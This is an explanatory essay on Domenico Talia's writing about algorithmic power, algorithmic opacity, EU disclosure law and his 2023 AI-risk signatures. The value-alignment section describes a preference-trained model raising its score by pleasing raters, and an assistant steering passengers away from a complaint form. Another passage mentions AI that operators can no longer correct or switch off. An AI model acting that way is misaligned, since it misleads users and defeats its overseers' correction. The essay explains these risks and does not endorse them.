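# Domenico Talia's Italian essays on algorithmic power and artificial intelligence

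## Who is Domenico Talia, and what has he written for the public?

Domenico Talia (born 1960) is an Italian computer scientist who writes for general readers about algorithms, big data and artificial intelligence. He is professor of computer engineering at the University of Calabria, in southern Italy. Between 2018 and 2023 he published three popular books about digital technology and its effect on who holds power. He also writes for newspapers and magazines, and in 2023 he signed two open letters warning of the dangers of advanced AI.

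### From parallel machines to social media data

According to his university page, Talia belongs to DIMES, the department that covers computer engineering, and leads SCALab, a laboratory for large-scale computing and data analysis. He is also an honorary professor at Amity University in India and an adjunct professor at Fuzhou University in China. In business, he is a partner at DtoK Lab. He has also founded start-ups and works as a technology consultant, according to Mazzotti's (2023) book review for the news site L'AntiDiplomatico, *Il futuro, l'intelligenza delle macchine e l'Impero degli Algoritmi*.

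His research began with parallel computing, which splits one large calculation among many processors working at the same time. The earliest of his books in SCALab's *Publications* is a 1993 volume on logic programming and parallel machines, which he wrote with Mario Cannataro and Giandomenico Spezzano. In the 2000s he edited several volumes on grids, which pool the computers of many institutions over a network. A 2015 book covers data analysis in the cloud, on computers rented from a provider's data centre, and a 2024 book covers programming big data applications. The engineering problem has stayed much the same for thirty years. The data become too large for any one machine, so the work has to be spread over many machines, which somebody has to own.

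The data the machines analyse has changed more, and since the late 2010s much of Talia's technical work has concerned people. In 2019 he published an article with Charlie Catlett and others on predicting where and when crimes will occur in a city. He followed it in 2020 with one article on forecasting ticket sales and adjusting prices in public transport, and another on measuring political polarization on social media with neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting layers of simple numerical units. A 2021 article covers influence maximization, the problem of choosing the few members of a social network who should receive a message first so that it reaches as many others as possible. More recent articles in SCALab's list include ones on deleting bots (automated accounts) before measuring polarization, uncovering false information, and using ChatGPT to help detect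 mental disorders from social media.

When Talia tells general readers that companies can work out a good deal about people from the traces they leave online, he is describing a kind of analysis he does himself. This gives his popular writing some authority on technical matters, but less on social ones. A paper on detecting polarization does not show whether accurately predicting a voter's opinions lets anyone change them, which is a question for political scientists and psychologists. Talia is also an industry insider through DtoK Lab and the start-ups, although a critic who builds such systems may be harder to fool about them.

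### Algorithms, data and machines that learn

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into a result, like the long division most people learn at school. Talia begins *L'impero dell'algoritmo* (2021), "The empire of the algorithm", with a prehistoric example that the newspaper La Ragione retells in its review *L'impero dell'algoritmo* (2021). People who needed a fire had to get heat, raise a flame, feed it and keep it going. This series of actions was an algorithm, even though nobody wrote it down. The word "algorithm" comes from the Latin spelling of al-Khwarizmi, the name of a ninth-century Persian astronomer and mathematician.

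Talia places the decisive change in the mid-twentieth century, when people began using algorithms to program electronic computers. From then on, according to the passage La Ragione quotes, an algorithm was "a sequence of instructions to give to a computer".

"Add wood when the flame is low" is a good instruction for someone who has seen a fire before. A computer has no such experience, so a programmer must specify how low the flame must be, how to measure it, and how much wood to add. This is tedious, but the machine can then repeat the steps millions of times a second, for millions of people, with nobody watching. Where a family that tended its fire badly lost only its own fire, a mistake in a program that sets prices or ranks news affects everyone who uses it.

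Mathematicians also found a limit to what exact steps can achieve, before electronic computers existed. Mazzotti quotes a statement from page 32 of the book that no mechanical method can decide, for every mathematical proposition, whether it is true or false. He credits it to the German mathematician David Hilbert, but Hilbert had asked for such a method, in 1928, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that none exists. To prove this, they first had to define what a mechanical method is, and the modern concept of an algorithm goes back to those definitions.

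The other terms are easier to grasp from a case. Take bus fares, since Talia has worked on ticket prices (what follows is a simplified illustration and not his method). A programmer can write a rule by hand: if four fifths of the seats have gone a week before departure, raise the fare by ten per cent. Anyone who reads the rule knows why the fare went up. Machine learning means building a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Here the programmer supplies records of past journeys and a formula with some adjustable numbers in it, for instance:

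expected sales = *a* + *b* × fare + *c* × days left before departure

The program starts with arbitrary values for *a*, *b* and *c*. It compares the formula's answers with the tickets that passengers bought, adjusts the three values slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the error hardly shrinks any more. The company can use the fitted formula to look for the fare that should bring in the most money. Nobody has written a rule about how passengers respond to prices. A person can still see roughly what the program has learned from the records by looking at three numbers, but not by looking at billions, which is one source of the opacity that Talia complains of.

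In *Le Big Tech e il racconto dell'intelligenza artificiale*, the political philosopher Daniela Tafani (2024) draws the same distinction between machine-learning systems, which construct models, and older programs, which follow instructions that a programmer wrote. She also objects to the vocabulary. In her view, "artificial intelligence" owes its success as a label to marketing, and "learning" is a human word for a statistical procedure. Talia uses such terms more freely. In his titles and subtitles he refers to the intelligence of machines and even to "thinking machines", though the systems underneath are enormously larger versions of the fitted formulas just described.

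Big data are collections too large or too fast-growing for ordinary tools such as spreadsheets. Very often they record what people do online, including their searches, purchases and posts, and the positions of their phones. Big data and machine learning reinforce each other, because more examples usually allow a better fit, a better service attracts more users, and every user adds more examples. La Ragione's reviewer singles out this point as the complication, "for good and ill", noting that algorithms now also learn from people's interactions with them and that the data they run on produce wealth.

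A large language model is a machine-learning system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the model to make it better at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. To write, the system repeatedly computes which pieces are likely to come next and adds one of them to the end of the text. ChatGPT, the chat program of the American company OpenAI, runs on models of this type. Talia (2022) writes about an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-3, in *Narrazioni e tecnologie*, an essay for the online history journal *Giornale di storia*. He says that GPT-3 generates a narrative many people would not know how to write, given only a few sentences and some indications of length and style.

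He is less exact about how it does so. He gives GPT-3 as an example of people acting by writing sequences of algorithmic steps, which in turn contain the logic for composing texts. Taken literally, that describes a program with hand-written rules. OpenAI's engineers wrote the training procedure, but any logic GPT-3 has for composing texts came from the training itself. This is a loose sentence in an essay for historians and shouldn't be given too much weight. Still, the difference matters to anyone who wants to hold such systems accountable, because a company can publish rules that its staff wrote but has no comparable list for a language model.

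Talia also uses the word "algorithm" broadly in the essay. He describes "Zuckerberg's algorithm" as the author of the Facebook news feed, and he means not just a list of steps but also the stored posts, the fitted models, the computers, and the company that sets their goals. Journalists use the word in the same way. The shorthand is convenient, but this meaning is far from the basic one, which includes steps with nothing political about them, such as those for lighting a fire.

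### The books and essays in order

Talia's first popular book is *La società calcolabile e i big data* ("The computable society and big data"), which the Calabrian publisher Rubbettino released in 2018. According to the publisher's description, the book starts from the idea that the digital world that began with the electronic computer has changed how people live, act and even think, and has gone well beyond what scientists foresaw a few decades ago. Talia calls a society computable when its life is recorded as data and passes through algorithms. World Scientific published an English version, *Big Data and the Computable Society*, in 2019. According to its abstract, the book covers privacy, the exercise of democracy, AI's effects on work, connected factories, social media and open data, among other topics, with questions and answers in each chapter to guide the reader. Two of its themes,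 the link between digital technology and power and the "risk of technological alienation", recur in everything he wrote afterwards.

*L'impero dell'algoritmo*, also from Rubbettino, has 218 pages and a narrower focus. Its thesis is roughly that algorithms now constantly affect every human life while a few large companies understand and control them, so more people need to understand them if citizens are to put them to civic use. The two reviews differ. La Ragione's reviewer praises the book for making the subject accessible to non-mathematicians, and presents both the fear of enslavement and the hope of an easier life. Mazzotti uses it to condemn American dominance in digital commerce and goes on to discuss the merits of Russian and Chinese engineers, but those remarks are his own. Only the sentences he puts in quotation marks, most of them with a page number, can safely be treated as Talia's,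 and even some of these are other people's words that Talia quotes.

*Narrazioni e tecnologie* appeared in issue 40 of *Giornale di storia*, for 2022, though the file dates from January 2023. It argues that search engines and social platforms now use scattered stored data to assemble the stories by which people understand the world, and that users who do not know how this works leave the choice of story to others. At the end it presents GPT-3 as a sign of where such writing might go, but it does not mention ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released on 30 November 2022. Both of Talia's Italian books are older, so he had set out most of his case about algorithms before the general public had used a language model.

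Talia published his latest book, *From Algorithms to Thinking Machines: The New Digital Power*, in English with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the international society of computer scientists. It came out on 20 October 2023, according to the record of one of its chapters, Talia's *Working with Algorithms* (2023). Its thesis is that algorithms have come to rule and shape the world, and that corporations, governments and autocratic regimes exploit them to influence people, laws and markets. Much of this is familiar from the earlier books, and the 2019 abstract already dealt with power, democracy and work. The later book adds social control, automatic decision-making and value alignment, the problem of making an AI system act in keeping with human values. Over five years, the main term in his titles changed from "big data" to "algorithms" and then to "thinking machines", roughly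 as the press's vocabulary changed in the same period.

Talia's newspaper columns are much harder to identify. Veltri (2023) notes in *Le ombre di Talia e le memorie dell'infanzia*, an article in *Il Quotidiano del Sud* of 12 May 2023, that Talia writes for daily papers and magazines, but gives no titles or dates. SCALab's *Press & Media* page lists six pieces from 2026 that could easily be mistaken for his, because they appear there without bylines. They come from the national daily *Il Fatto Quotidiano* and the technology site *Agenda Digitale*. One is about AI that agrees with its users even when they are going astray, and another is about why anyone should do a task that a machine can do. Fabrizio Marozzo, Talia's colleague in the laboratory and frequent co-author, lists these columns as his own work. The subjects also fit Marozzo's research, since his technical articles of the same year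 include one on the tendency of AI systems to flatter the user. The columns are therefore not evidence of what Talia thinks. The best source for his views is the *Giornale di storia* essay, which carries his name and sets out a complete argument, followed by the abstracts of his books, the passages that reviewers quote from them, and his 2023 press interviews.

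## How, in Talia's account, do algorithms give some people power over others?

Algorithmic power is the ability to steer what people see, buy, earn or decide by controlling the algorithms they depend on. Talia explains how a company or a government acquires it, starting with the data people leave behind every day and ending with the weak position of anyone who wants to object to the result. His argument is spread across three works: his 2019 book, *L'impero dell'algoritmo*, and the *Giornale di storia* essay.

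### From data to power

In the opening chapter of *Big Data and the Computable Society*, Talia observes that people write online much as they talk, quickly and without much thought. Unlike spoken words, their messages and posts stay in the memory of devices "for years or forever", though most deserve to disappear. In the computable society, somebody can trace people's behaviour through these and other records, such as purchases, and use it in calculations. Anticipatory shipping, the subject of one chapter, means moving goods towards customers who have not ordered them yet, because their past purchases make an order likely.

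Talia's own example of what algorithms can discover is an experiment by the psychologist Julia Mossbridge and her group at Northwestern University in Illinois. They recorded the brain waves of 28 volunteers reading words from a Zola novel one at a time, sometimes in Zola's order and sometimes in random order. From the recordings, an algorithm identified with 90 per cent accuracy whether a reader had understood the text. Talia concludes that a machine can know things about human beings that humans cannot grasp themselves. The experiment supports less than that, because detecting whether someone is reading Zola or the same words scrambled is easier than detecting whether a reader is following an argument. Few people wear electrodes in daily life, so everyday inferences from purchases and contacts would have made his point better.

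Most people can do little with their own records, because one person's purchases are worth almost nothing alone. Combined with those of ten million others, they let a company estimate what that person will buy next. On page 11 of *L'impero dell'algoritmo*, in a passage Mazzotti quotes, Talia describes a market in data about every part of life, where only a few participants, "the great IT giants", know what is traded and what the digital goods are really worth. Anyone who exchanges data for a free service therefore does so without being able to judge what the data is worth.

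Talia calls the people who run this market a "new technological elite" and the new *razza padrona* (roughly, "breed of bosses") of billions of lives. Many Italians know the phrase from a 1974 book by the journalists Eugenio Scalfari and Giuseppe Turani about the managers of state-owned industry. Mazzotti, rather than Talia, makes the harsher claims in the same review that secret state organizations share control of the algorithms and that Uber and Amazon misuse surveillance algorithms.

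Data alone give their owners only knowledge. Talia asks, on pages 184 and 185, how algorithms can change reality when they are immaterial and merely manipulate information. One answer is that people act on the algorithms' output. A search ranking, for example, has an effect because a billion people click on the links at the top.

In the essay, Talia compares a book with a database to explain how users lose the choice. A book's author fixes the order of the words, and readers can only interpret them. A database holds all its records at once, and they form a story only when somebody extracts some of them in a certain order, for instance with a query in SQL, a standard database language. Someone with a table of ten thousand vacancies could ask for every nursing post within thirty kilometres, best paid first, and the resulting list would be her own work. On a platform, the company's engineers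 have written most of the query before she arrives. Talia argues that the reader's choice is real only if she knows the logic of the database.

The essay is not quite consistent here. Talia's argument about power depends on companies having a purpose when they choose what people see, but he also describes what search engines and social platforms offer their readers as almost random, a "narrative randomization" that drifts towards chaos. If that were right, nobody would be steering the readers. A company that orders posts by the likelihood of a click has a purpose, even if the page looks chaotic.

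People who dislike the outcome can complain to the whole world online, but Talia expects little from this. He borrows the term "digital swarm" from the philosopher Byung-Chul Han and describes online outrage as "a protest made of digital screams, which does not change the power relationships". It acts like a placebo. The anger rises and fades within days, while those who hold power use the same channels to spread their own messages.

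Some scholars of digital media think this kind of account portrays people as too passive. Couldry and Powell, in *Big Data from the Bottom Up*, argue that theories of algorithmic power have neglected how people use data for their own purposes, as when community organizations use analytics. Treré (2023) also warns against overlooking people's remaining ability to resist. Talia does leave people a little room to act. He thinks members of the swarm are weakly connected, whereas Han considers them isolated, and he credits a small minority with using digital media deliberately and well.

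Still, Talia is too pessimistic about protest. In August 2020 England's exam regulator used a statistical model that lowered nearly two fifths of the A-level grades teachers had proposed. Pupils protested online and outside the Department for Education, and the government dropped the model four days after the results came out. Talia could reply that the street protests mattered more than the online ones, and that the pupils were opposing a government, which voters can remove.

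### Companies, governments and autocratic regimes

In his 2023 essay, Talia lists governments and autocratic regimes alongside companies among those who exploit algorithms. His 2019 book already had chapters called "Spied Democracy or Transparent Society?" and "Surveillance and Digital Politics". In the essay he also includes "manipulators", who work online for political, economic or commercial ends. They store material in the network and present users with stories that are ready to consume. They don't need to own the platform. A political campaign that knows which posts a feed ranks highly can benefit from the ranking without controlling it, so some of the power goes to those who understand the system best.

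Listing companies and states together is reasonable as a warning, since a government can buy or demand the records a company has collected. But while a platform can make a shop's page hard to find or close an account, a state can also fine and imprison people. Large companies answer only to Wall Street, as Talia put it in 2023, whereas an elected government can lose office and an autocratic regime has little to fear from investors or voters. Disclosure rules may restrain a company that has to obey a court, but they are not much use against a regime that controls the courts.

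### Three sources of opacity

Algorithmic opacity means that people affected by an algorithm's decision cannot find out how it was made. *Opacità algoritmica e sovranità epistemica nel contesto del capitalismo delle piattaforme* (Sansò, 2025) adopts the researcher Jenna Burrell's distinction between three sources of opacity. Companies and states keep their systems secret, most people lack the technical knowledge to understand them, and some machine-learning models are too complex even for their makers to explain.

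Talia mentions all three but does not distinguish between them. He writes in the essay that the platforms combine posts by a logic their users do not know, and that many users lack the knowledge and tools to work with the database. On page 208 of *L'impero dell'algoritmo* he quotes the researcher Kevin Slavin as saying that we are now writing algorithms we cannot read.

An invented example, not Talia's, shows why it helps to separate them. A company receives 800 applications for an accounting job. It rents a program that scores each applicant, and the recruiter reads only the top 40 applications. One applicant has six years' experience, an accounting certificate and a two-year gap from when she was looking after her father. She receives an automatic rejection and wants to know why.

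Suppose first that the program is simple. It gives 10 points for each year of experience and 20 for the certificate, and subtracts 15 for each year out of work. Her score is 60 + 20 − 30 = 50, and the fortieth applicant has 65. She could easily follow this, but the supplier treats the formula as a trade secret and not even the recruiter has seen it. The remedy is to require the supplier to disclose the formula, either to her or to an inspector or court that can keep it secret. If she sees it, she learns that the gap took 30 points off her score and lost her the interview, which a course in computer science would not have taught her.

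Suppose the supplier does disclose its method, in a file with 300 variables, their statistical weights and several pages of code. A statistician could find the penalty for gaps in an afternoon, but the applicant could not, so the decision is as opaque to her as before. She needs a plain explanation, or somebody who can read the file for her, such as a trade union or a regulator. Education would also help, but it is slow and she needs a job this month.

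Finally, suppose that the program is a large neural network trained on records of the people the company hired in the past. Even if the supplier publishes every number in the network, its engineers may not know why the applicant came 212th. Drawing on the philosopher Florian Boge, Sansò distinguishes between not understanding how training adjusted those numbers and not understanding which patterns the network picked up from the data. The patterns are what matter to the applicant, because the network may be penalizing the gap, her postcode, or something correlated with being a woman.

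Neither disclosure nor teaching solves this. The company could go back to a simpler model, perhaps losing some accuracy. It could also test the network from outside by changing one item in her application and running it again. If removing the gap moves her from 212th to 35th, the gap matters, even if nobody can interpret the numbers inside the network. Running such tests on many applicants would show whether the program treats carers or women worse, but wouldn't fully explain how it works.

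Sansò follows the philosopher Paul Humphreys in calling a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything relevant about it. The same ranking can be clear to the supplier's statistician, partly clear to the recruiter and opaque to the applicant. Specialists also depend on one another, since no single engineer understands every part of a large system. Talia therefore draws too sharp a line between those who understand algorithms and those who do not, even inside the companies he has in mind.

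Understanding an algorithm doesn't remove the power it gives some people over others, either. An applicant who knows exactly how much the gap lowered her ranking still has no interview, and the company can keep its formula. To change the outcome, she needs a right to have a person reconsider her case, a law against penalizing such gaps, or other employers who rank people differently.

### Disclosure that few people can read

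Talia's essay suggests that disclosure may do nothing for most people if they cannot understand what a company discloses, because he makes real choice depend on people's own knowledge. Sansò also doubts that a general principle of transparency achieves much. He thinks it has not been put into practice, and that lawmakers should design a separate instrument for each cause of opacity.

But few people can read a company's accounts either, and publishing them still restrains managers, because analysts, journalists and tax inspectors read them. A few competent readers can protect many other people if they have time, a reason to look and someone to report to who can act. Outsiders can sometimes detect problems without any disclosure. An LSE blog post on the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who blames the secrecy around algorithms more than the algorithms themselves, mentions research by Latanya Sweeney.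 Without needing Google's code, she found that Google searches for African-American names brought up results linking those names to arrest records, while searches for names associated with white people did not. Talia is right that ignorance leaves people dependent on others, but some of those others can act in their interest.

European law has long relied on disclosure. Talia quotes the jurist Stefano Rodotà, who warned of a "dictatorship of the algorithm" and noted that a European directive already gave everyone the right to know the logic applied in automated processing of their data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation replaced that directive in 2018 and kept a version of the right. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied it in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to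 an intelligible explanation of the procedure actually used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Where the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or authority must see the information and weigh the interests on both sides. The ruling addresses both secrecy and the lack of technical knowledge, but it does not make neural networks easier to explain.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, goes further, but its rules for hiring software do not apply yet. It classes programs that filter or evaluate job applicants as high-risk. Their suppliers will have to document and test them and give employers the information needed to interpret the results, and employers will have to tell applicants that they use such a program. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed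 them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, to 2 August 2028. An Italian turned down for a job because of a ranking program in December 2026 can rely on the data protection rules, but the AI Act's rules for hiring software will not apply for another year.

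### How concentrated is control?

Talia's argument also depends on this power being concentrated among a few people, and others agree that it is. D'Ippolito (2026) told an Italian conference in June that the big tech companies, with their dominant position in digital infrastructure, no longer count as ordinary firms in competitive markets. Burrell and Fourcade, in *The Society of Algorithms*, describe a "coding elite" that has gained power through technical control of the digital means of production. This group is close to Talia's technological elite. In both accounts, the elite could be the people who write the algorithms or the people who own them. The distinction matters because an engineer can write a ranking program without having any say in what it is for. Talia's emphasis on data, wealth and data centres suggests that he mainly means the owners.

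Open-weight models are the best evidence against the idea that AI concentrates power in a few companies. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download, run and modify them. The best ones are Chinese and only some months behind the strongest models that American companies sell. An employer, a university or a small state can therefore use very capable AI without permission from OpenAI or Google, which was not the case when Talia wrote about GPT-3. A company with a better model is ahead for a while, but it probably won't have a lasting monopoly.

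The machines that train the models are much harder to share. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, has an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, about as much as a large nuclear reactor supplies. Very few organizations can pay for a site like that. Everyone else depends on models published by a few companies, which could stop publishing them.

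For the platforms that Talia mostly writes about, free models make less difference than either side of this comparison suggests. Someone who downloads a model does not get Google's search records, Amazon's sales history or the contacts of Facebook's users. They don't get the users either, so a rival feed can have an excellent algorithm and no readers. In hiring, power can concentrate without big tech. If most employers rent the same ranking program, the applicant with the two-year gap will rank low at most of them, even though thousands of employers make their own decisions.

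## What does Talia think AI can do, and why did he sign two warnings about it?

Talia's argument about power does not depend on AI being especially capable, since a hiring program can keep someone from getting an interview even if it is bad at judging accountants. But the two open letters he signed in the spring of 2023 concern systems far more advanced than a ranking program, and their warnings assume that such systems are highly capable. He explained each signature to the press.

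### What he credits machines with

Talia's essay on GPT-3 shows that he thought highly of language models before ChatGPT made them famous. In a 2023 interview with the news service Tgcom24, quoted by the technology site TecnoAndroid, he called recent AI technologies "formidable" and said they could carry out very complex tasks that only humans had managed until then. On 3 October that year, the news site Key4biz published his column "Il giornalismo futuro lo produrranno gli algoritmi?" ("Will algorithms produce the journalism of the future?").

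The title of Talia's 2023 book refers to "thinking machines", but in his two interviews he attributes no wishes or feelings to AI systems. He is less careful about how they work. He told Arcangelo Rociola of La Repubblica, whose article *L'appello di Musk e mille esperti* (2023) appeared on 29 March, that chatbots "answer directly from search engines". This was roughly true of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran a web search and passed the results to GPT-4. ChatGPT ordinarily composed answers from what it had learned in training, and could invent a source without searching. This difference is relevant to his worry about disinformation, because correcting a false web page may stop a search-based chatbot from repeating it, but does not stop a model from producing a falsehood by itself.

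The remark in *L'impero dell'algoritmo* about mechanical methods in mathematics rules out only a single method that works for all propositions. A machine can still prove any number of particular ones, so the remark doesn't set a general limit on AI. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely a fast program can approximate the best solution to certain puzzles. Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. The result supports Talia's description of AI as "formidable".

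Italians still argue about what such systems "really" are. One example is *Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, a discussion of a 2026 open letter on Nexa, a mailing list hosted at the Polytechnic University of Turin.

### Value alignment

Besides value alignment, Talia's 2023 book discusses ethical principles in programming and "human value insertion" into AI algorithms, according to the description on the bookselling site AbeBooks. "Insertion" suggests that a programmer can write a value into the code like any other rule. Developers of a language model instead have to reward the behaviour they want and hope it carries over to situations they did not test.

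One common method begins with people comparing pairs of answers. A rater sees answers A and B to the same question and picks the better one. From many thousands of such choices, the developers fit a separate model that gives every answer a score, *r*. They adjust its numbers until this formula matches the raters' choices as closely as possible:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

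If the two answers have equal scores, the probability is one half. If A scores two points more than B, it is about 0.88. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The score only approximates what people want. Raters prefer answers that look right to them, including some confident wrong ones they have no time to check, so a model can raise its score by pleasing people instead of informing them. Similarly, if a bus company rewards an automated assistant for reducing complaints, the assistant might give passengers better information or steer them away from the complaint form. Either would reduce the number of complaints filed, and the company may not notice for months which one is happening.

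Even a perfect alignment method would not settle whose values to use. Passengers want cheap tickets, drivers want reasonable shifts and shareholders want profits. The companies that train the models now make most of these choices, which makes alignment part of Talia's usual subject, who holds power.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in late March 2023. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. Rociola's article mistakenly describes the appeal as a call to halt the training of GPT-4 itself, which OpenAI had already finished. More than 1,000 people had signed by 29 March, according to the introduction to Il Sole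 24 Ore's Italian translation of the letter, *Sospendere gli esperimenti avanzati di intelligenza artificiale* (2023).

Talia was one of them. "We know you can't stop innovation, but this is an exceptional case," he told Rociola. He said that even the people who create these technologies are unclear about what they can do, that everything was happening too fast, and that an even more powerful GPT-5 might be ready within months. He also said the technologies would change the work of hundreds of millions of people, above all those in intellectual jobs. The signatories were addressing the large private companies, which he said have interests only on Wall Street, and he thought it helped that fellow entrepreneurs had signed as well as academics. The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, the head of OpenAI's competitor Stability AI.

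His claim about the creators is partly right. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI's engineers accurately predicted the model's final error at guessing the next word. They extrapolated from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Some abilities were harder to predict. In one test, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible when someone made it, regardless of the result. Larger models had been doing worse at this than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The engineers therefore knew roughly how good the model would be on average, but had to test it to find out much of what it could do.

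Talia's best reason for a pause also shows why the signatories' condition would have been hard to enforce as they worded it. If a laboratory discovers a model's abilities only by training and testing it, nobody can tell beforehand whether the next model will be more powerful than GPT-4. A regulator needs something to measure in advance, such as the number of calculations used in training. EU lawmakers later took this approach in the AI Act, which places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, unless the developer can show that a model does not present the risks those duties address.

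Asked about the risks, Talia said that the tools could go out of control and that people might not understand why they do certain things. He seems to have meant something milder than researchers who worry about extinction, who use "loss of control" for a system that acts against its operators' wishes and that they can no longer correct or switch off. He went on to ask who controls the answers and who can prevent chatbots from spreading disinformation, perhaps in particularly sensitive communities. That describes a company that has released a product to millions of people without being able to check what it tells them. The more dramatic forecast at the end of the article, of possibly devastating effects within months or even weeks, is Rociola's.

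### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories declare that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Talia is listed among the AI scientists, far below Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organization confirmed signatories' identities by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

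TecnoAndroid quotes four reasons Talia gave Tgcom24 for signing. People could use AI to manipulate information on a global scale, make unchecked decisions with social consequences, build or direct robot soldiers and military infrastructure, or replace human workers on a large scale. He thought the real possibility of these scenarios was reason enough to warn "all citizens" of the risk by signing.

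All four are harms that people cause by using AI, and none is extinction. Talia speaks of negative effects on "part of the human race", not all of it. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, distinguishes immediate risks, such as malicious use and misinformation, from the risk that future AIs could threaten human existence. He asks governments and the industry to confront both. Most of the harms Talia lists are immediate risks, but the sentence he signed is about extinction.

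Military use comes closest to connecting what Talia thinks AI can do with the warnings he signed. If automated systems judged whether a nuclear attack was under way, a false alarm could start a war before any officer had time to question it. Talia would have to add nuclear weapons to the argument himself, since robot soldiers alone would not be enough. Even then, many people might survive a nuclear war.

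Unchecked decisions and lost jobs could also have consequences beyond those Talia describes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states and economies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight. Once AI can do these things, governments and companies would have less reason to look after the population. Citizens would also find it harder to resist, having lost the power to strike or withhold taxes. Humanity could end up unable to protect itself even if no machine ever rebelled. Anyone who accepts the whole argument has a reason to connect unemployment with extinction, but its later steps are speculative and Talia doesn't mention them.

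Someone can sign the sentence without thinking extinction is likely, because it gives no probability. A small chance of killing everyone might deserve as much attention as pandemics. But a signatory still needs some account of how AI could kill everyone, and Talia's four reasons do not provide one. His worry in March about tools that go out of control would have been a better start. The four reasons justify a different warning, about misuse and social disruption. He seems to have signed to raise a general alarm, which is understandable, but readers who see a computer engineer's name under that sentence will assume he means it literally.

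### Do such warnings help the companies?

Two days after the extinction statement came out, the Italian news site L'Indipendente attacked it in *L'ipocrisia del «rischio di estinzione» denunciato dai boss dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2023). The article accuses the industry's leaders of fuelling unrestrained alarmism and drawing public attention away from the real dangers of AI. It criticises both the executives' motives and the effect on public debate.

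A warning that a product might end the world also advertises how powerful the product is. Italian critics had already made this complaint about the pause letter. One objected that its claim about AI becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" relied on research by investors in OpenAI, and that the appeal to slow these products therefore helped to sell them. Musk strengthened the critics' case by registering his own AI company, xAI, in the same month that he signed. Talia saw the presence of entrepreneurs as a strength of the letter, but for these reasons it was also a weakness.

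Some signatories can fairly be accused of advertising, but that is weak evidence against their warning, since an executive with something to sell can still be right about a danger. Talia has a data-analysis business but no product that competes with ChatGPT, and his distrust of companies that answer only to Wall Street does not promote them.

A contributor to the Nexa list makes the complaint about distraction more harshly in *[Un'alternativa a] Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The contributor calls the pause letter insulting because its signatories talk about phantom future risks as if they had not noticed the real and painful harm already happening. The contributor's examples are the exploitation of people, data and natural resources, and the release of deliberately deceptive tools that pollute information and manipulate inexperienced users.

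Talia can answer part of this criticism from his interviews. He spoke to Rociola about disinformation and to Tgcom24 about decisions that nobody checks. Both were happening in 2023, and he and the Nexa contributor agree about them. His reasons do not include the natural resources that data centres consume or the people whose labour helps train the models, so that part of the criticism stands. People who study present harms can also worry about future ones. The sociologist Nick Couldry, who wrote with Alison Powell about how people use data for their own purposes, studies present harms and also signed the extinction statement.

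In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public, using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but remained as worried as before about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the strong version of the complaint. However, the study measured individual opinions. Parliaments and newspapers have limited time and space, so talk of extinction could still take attention away from immediate harms there.

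In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched another appeal, this time against superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. L'Indipendente's *Numerose figure pubbliche chiedono di bandire la superintelligenza artificiale* (2025) finds the appeal somewhat alarmist and says that neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence, which would match human abilities, appears to be within reach of research. A year later, AI is proving theorems that had defeated specialists for decades, so the claim that such systems are out of reach is no longer a safe reason to dismiss the subject.

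A more constructive objection is that governments should fund public AI research instead of trying to slow private research. Talia's remark about Wall Street supports this, because a university laboratory does not have to please investors. But governments could do both, and the pause letter's demands included public funding for AI safety research. A public laboratory would also have trouble affording the machines it needed, and it would not slow OpenAI's or Google's training of their next models.

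### What happened after 2023

GPT-5 took much longer than Talia feared. In April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training it, and OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, more than two years after the interview. The pace then picked up, and by November 2026 the company was announcing its next generation of models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A six-month pause would have ended in the autumn of 2023. It could have given people some time to write safety rules, but little compared with the time GPT-5 took to arrive.

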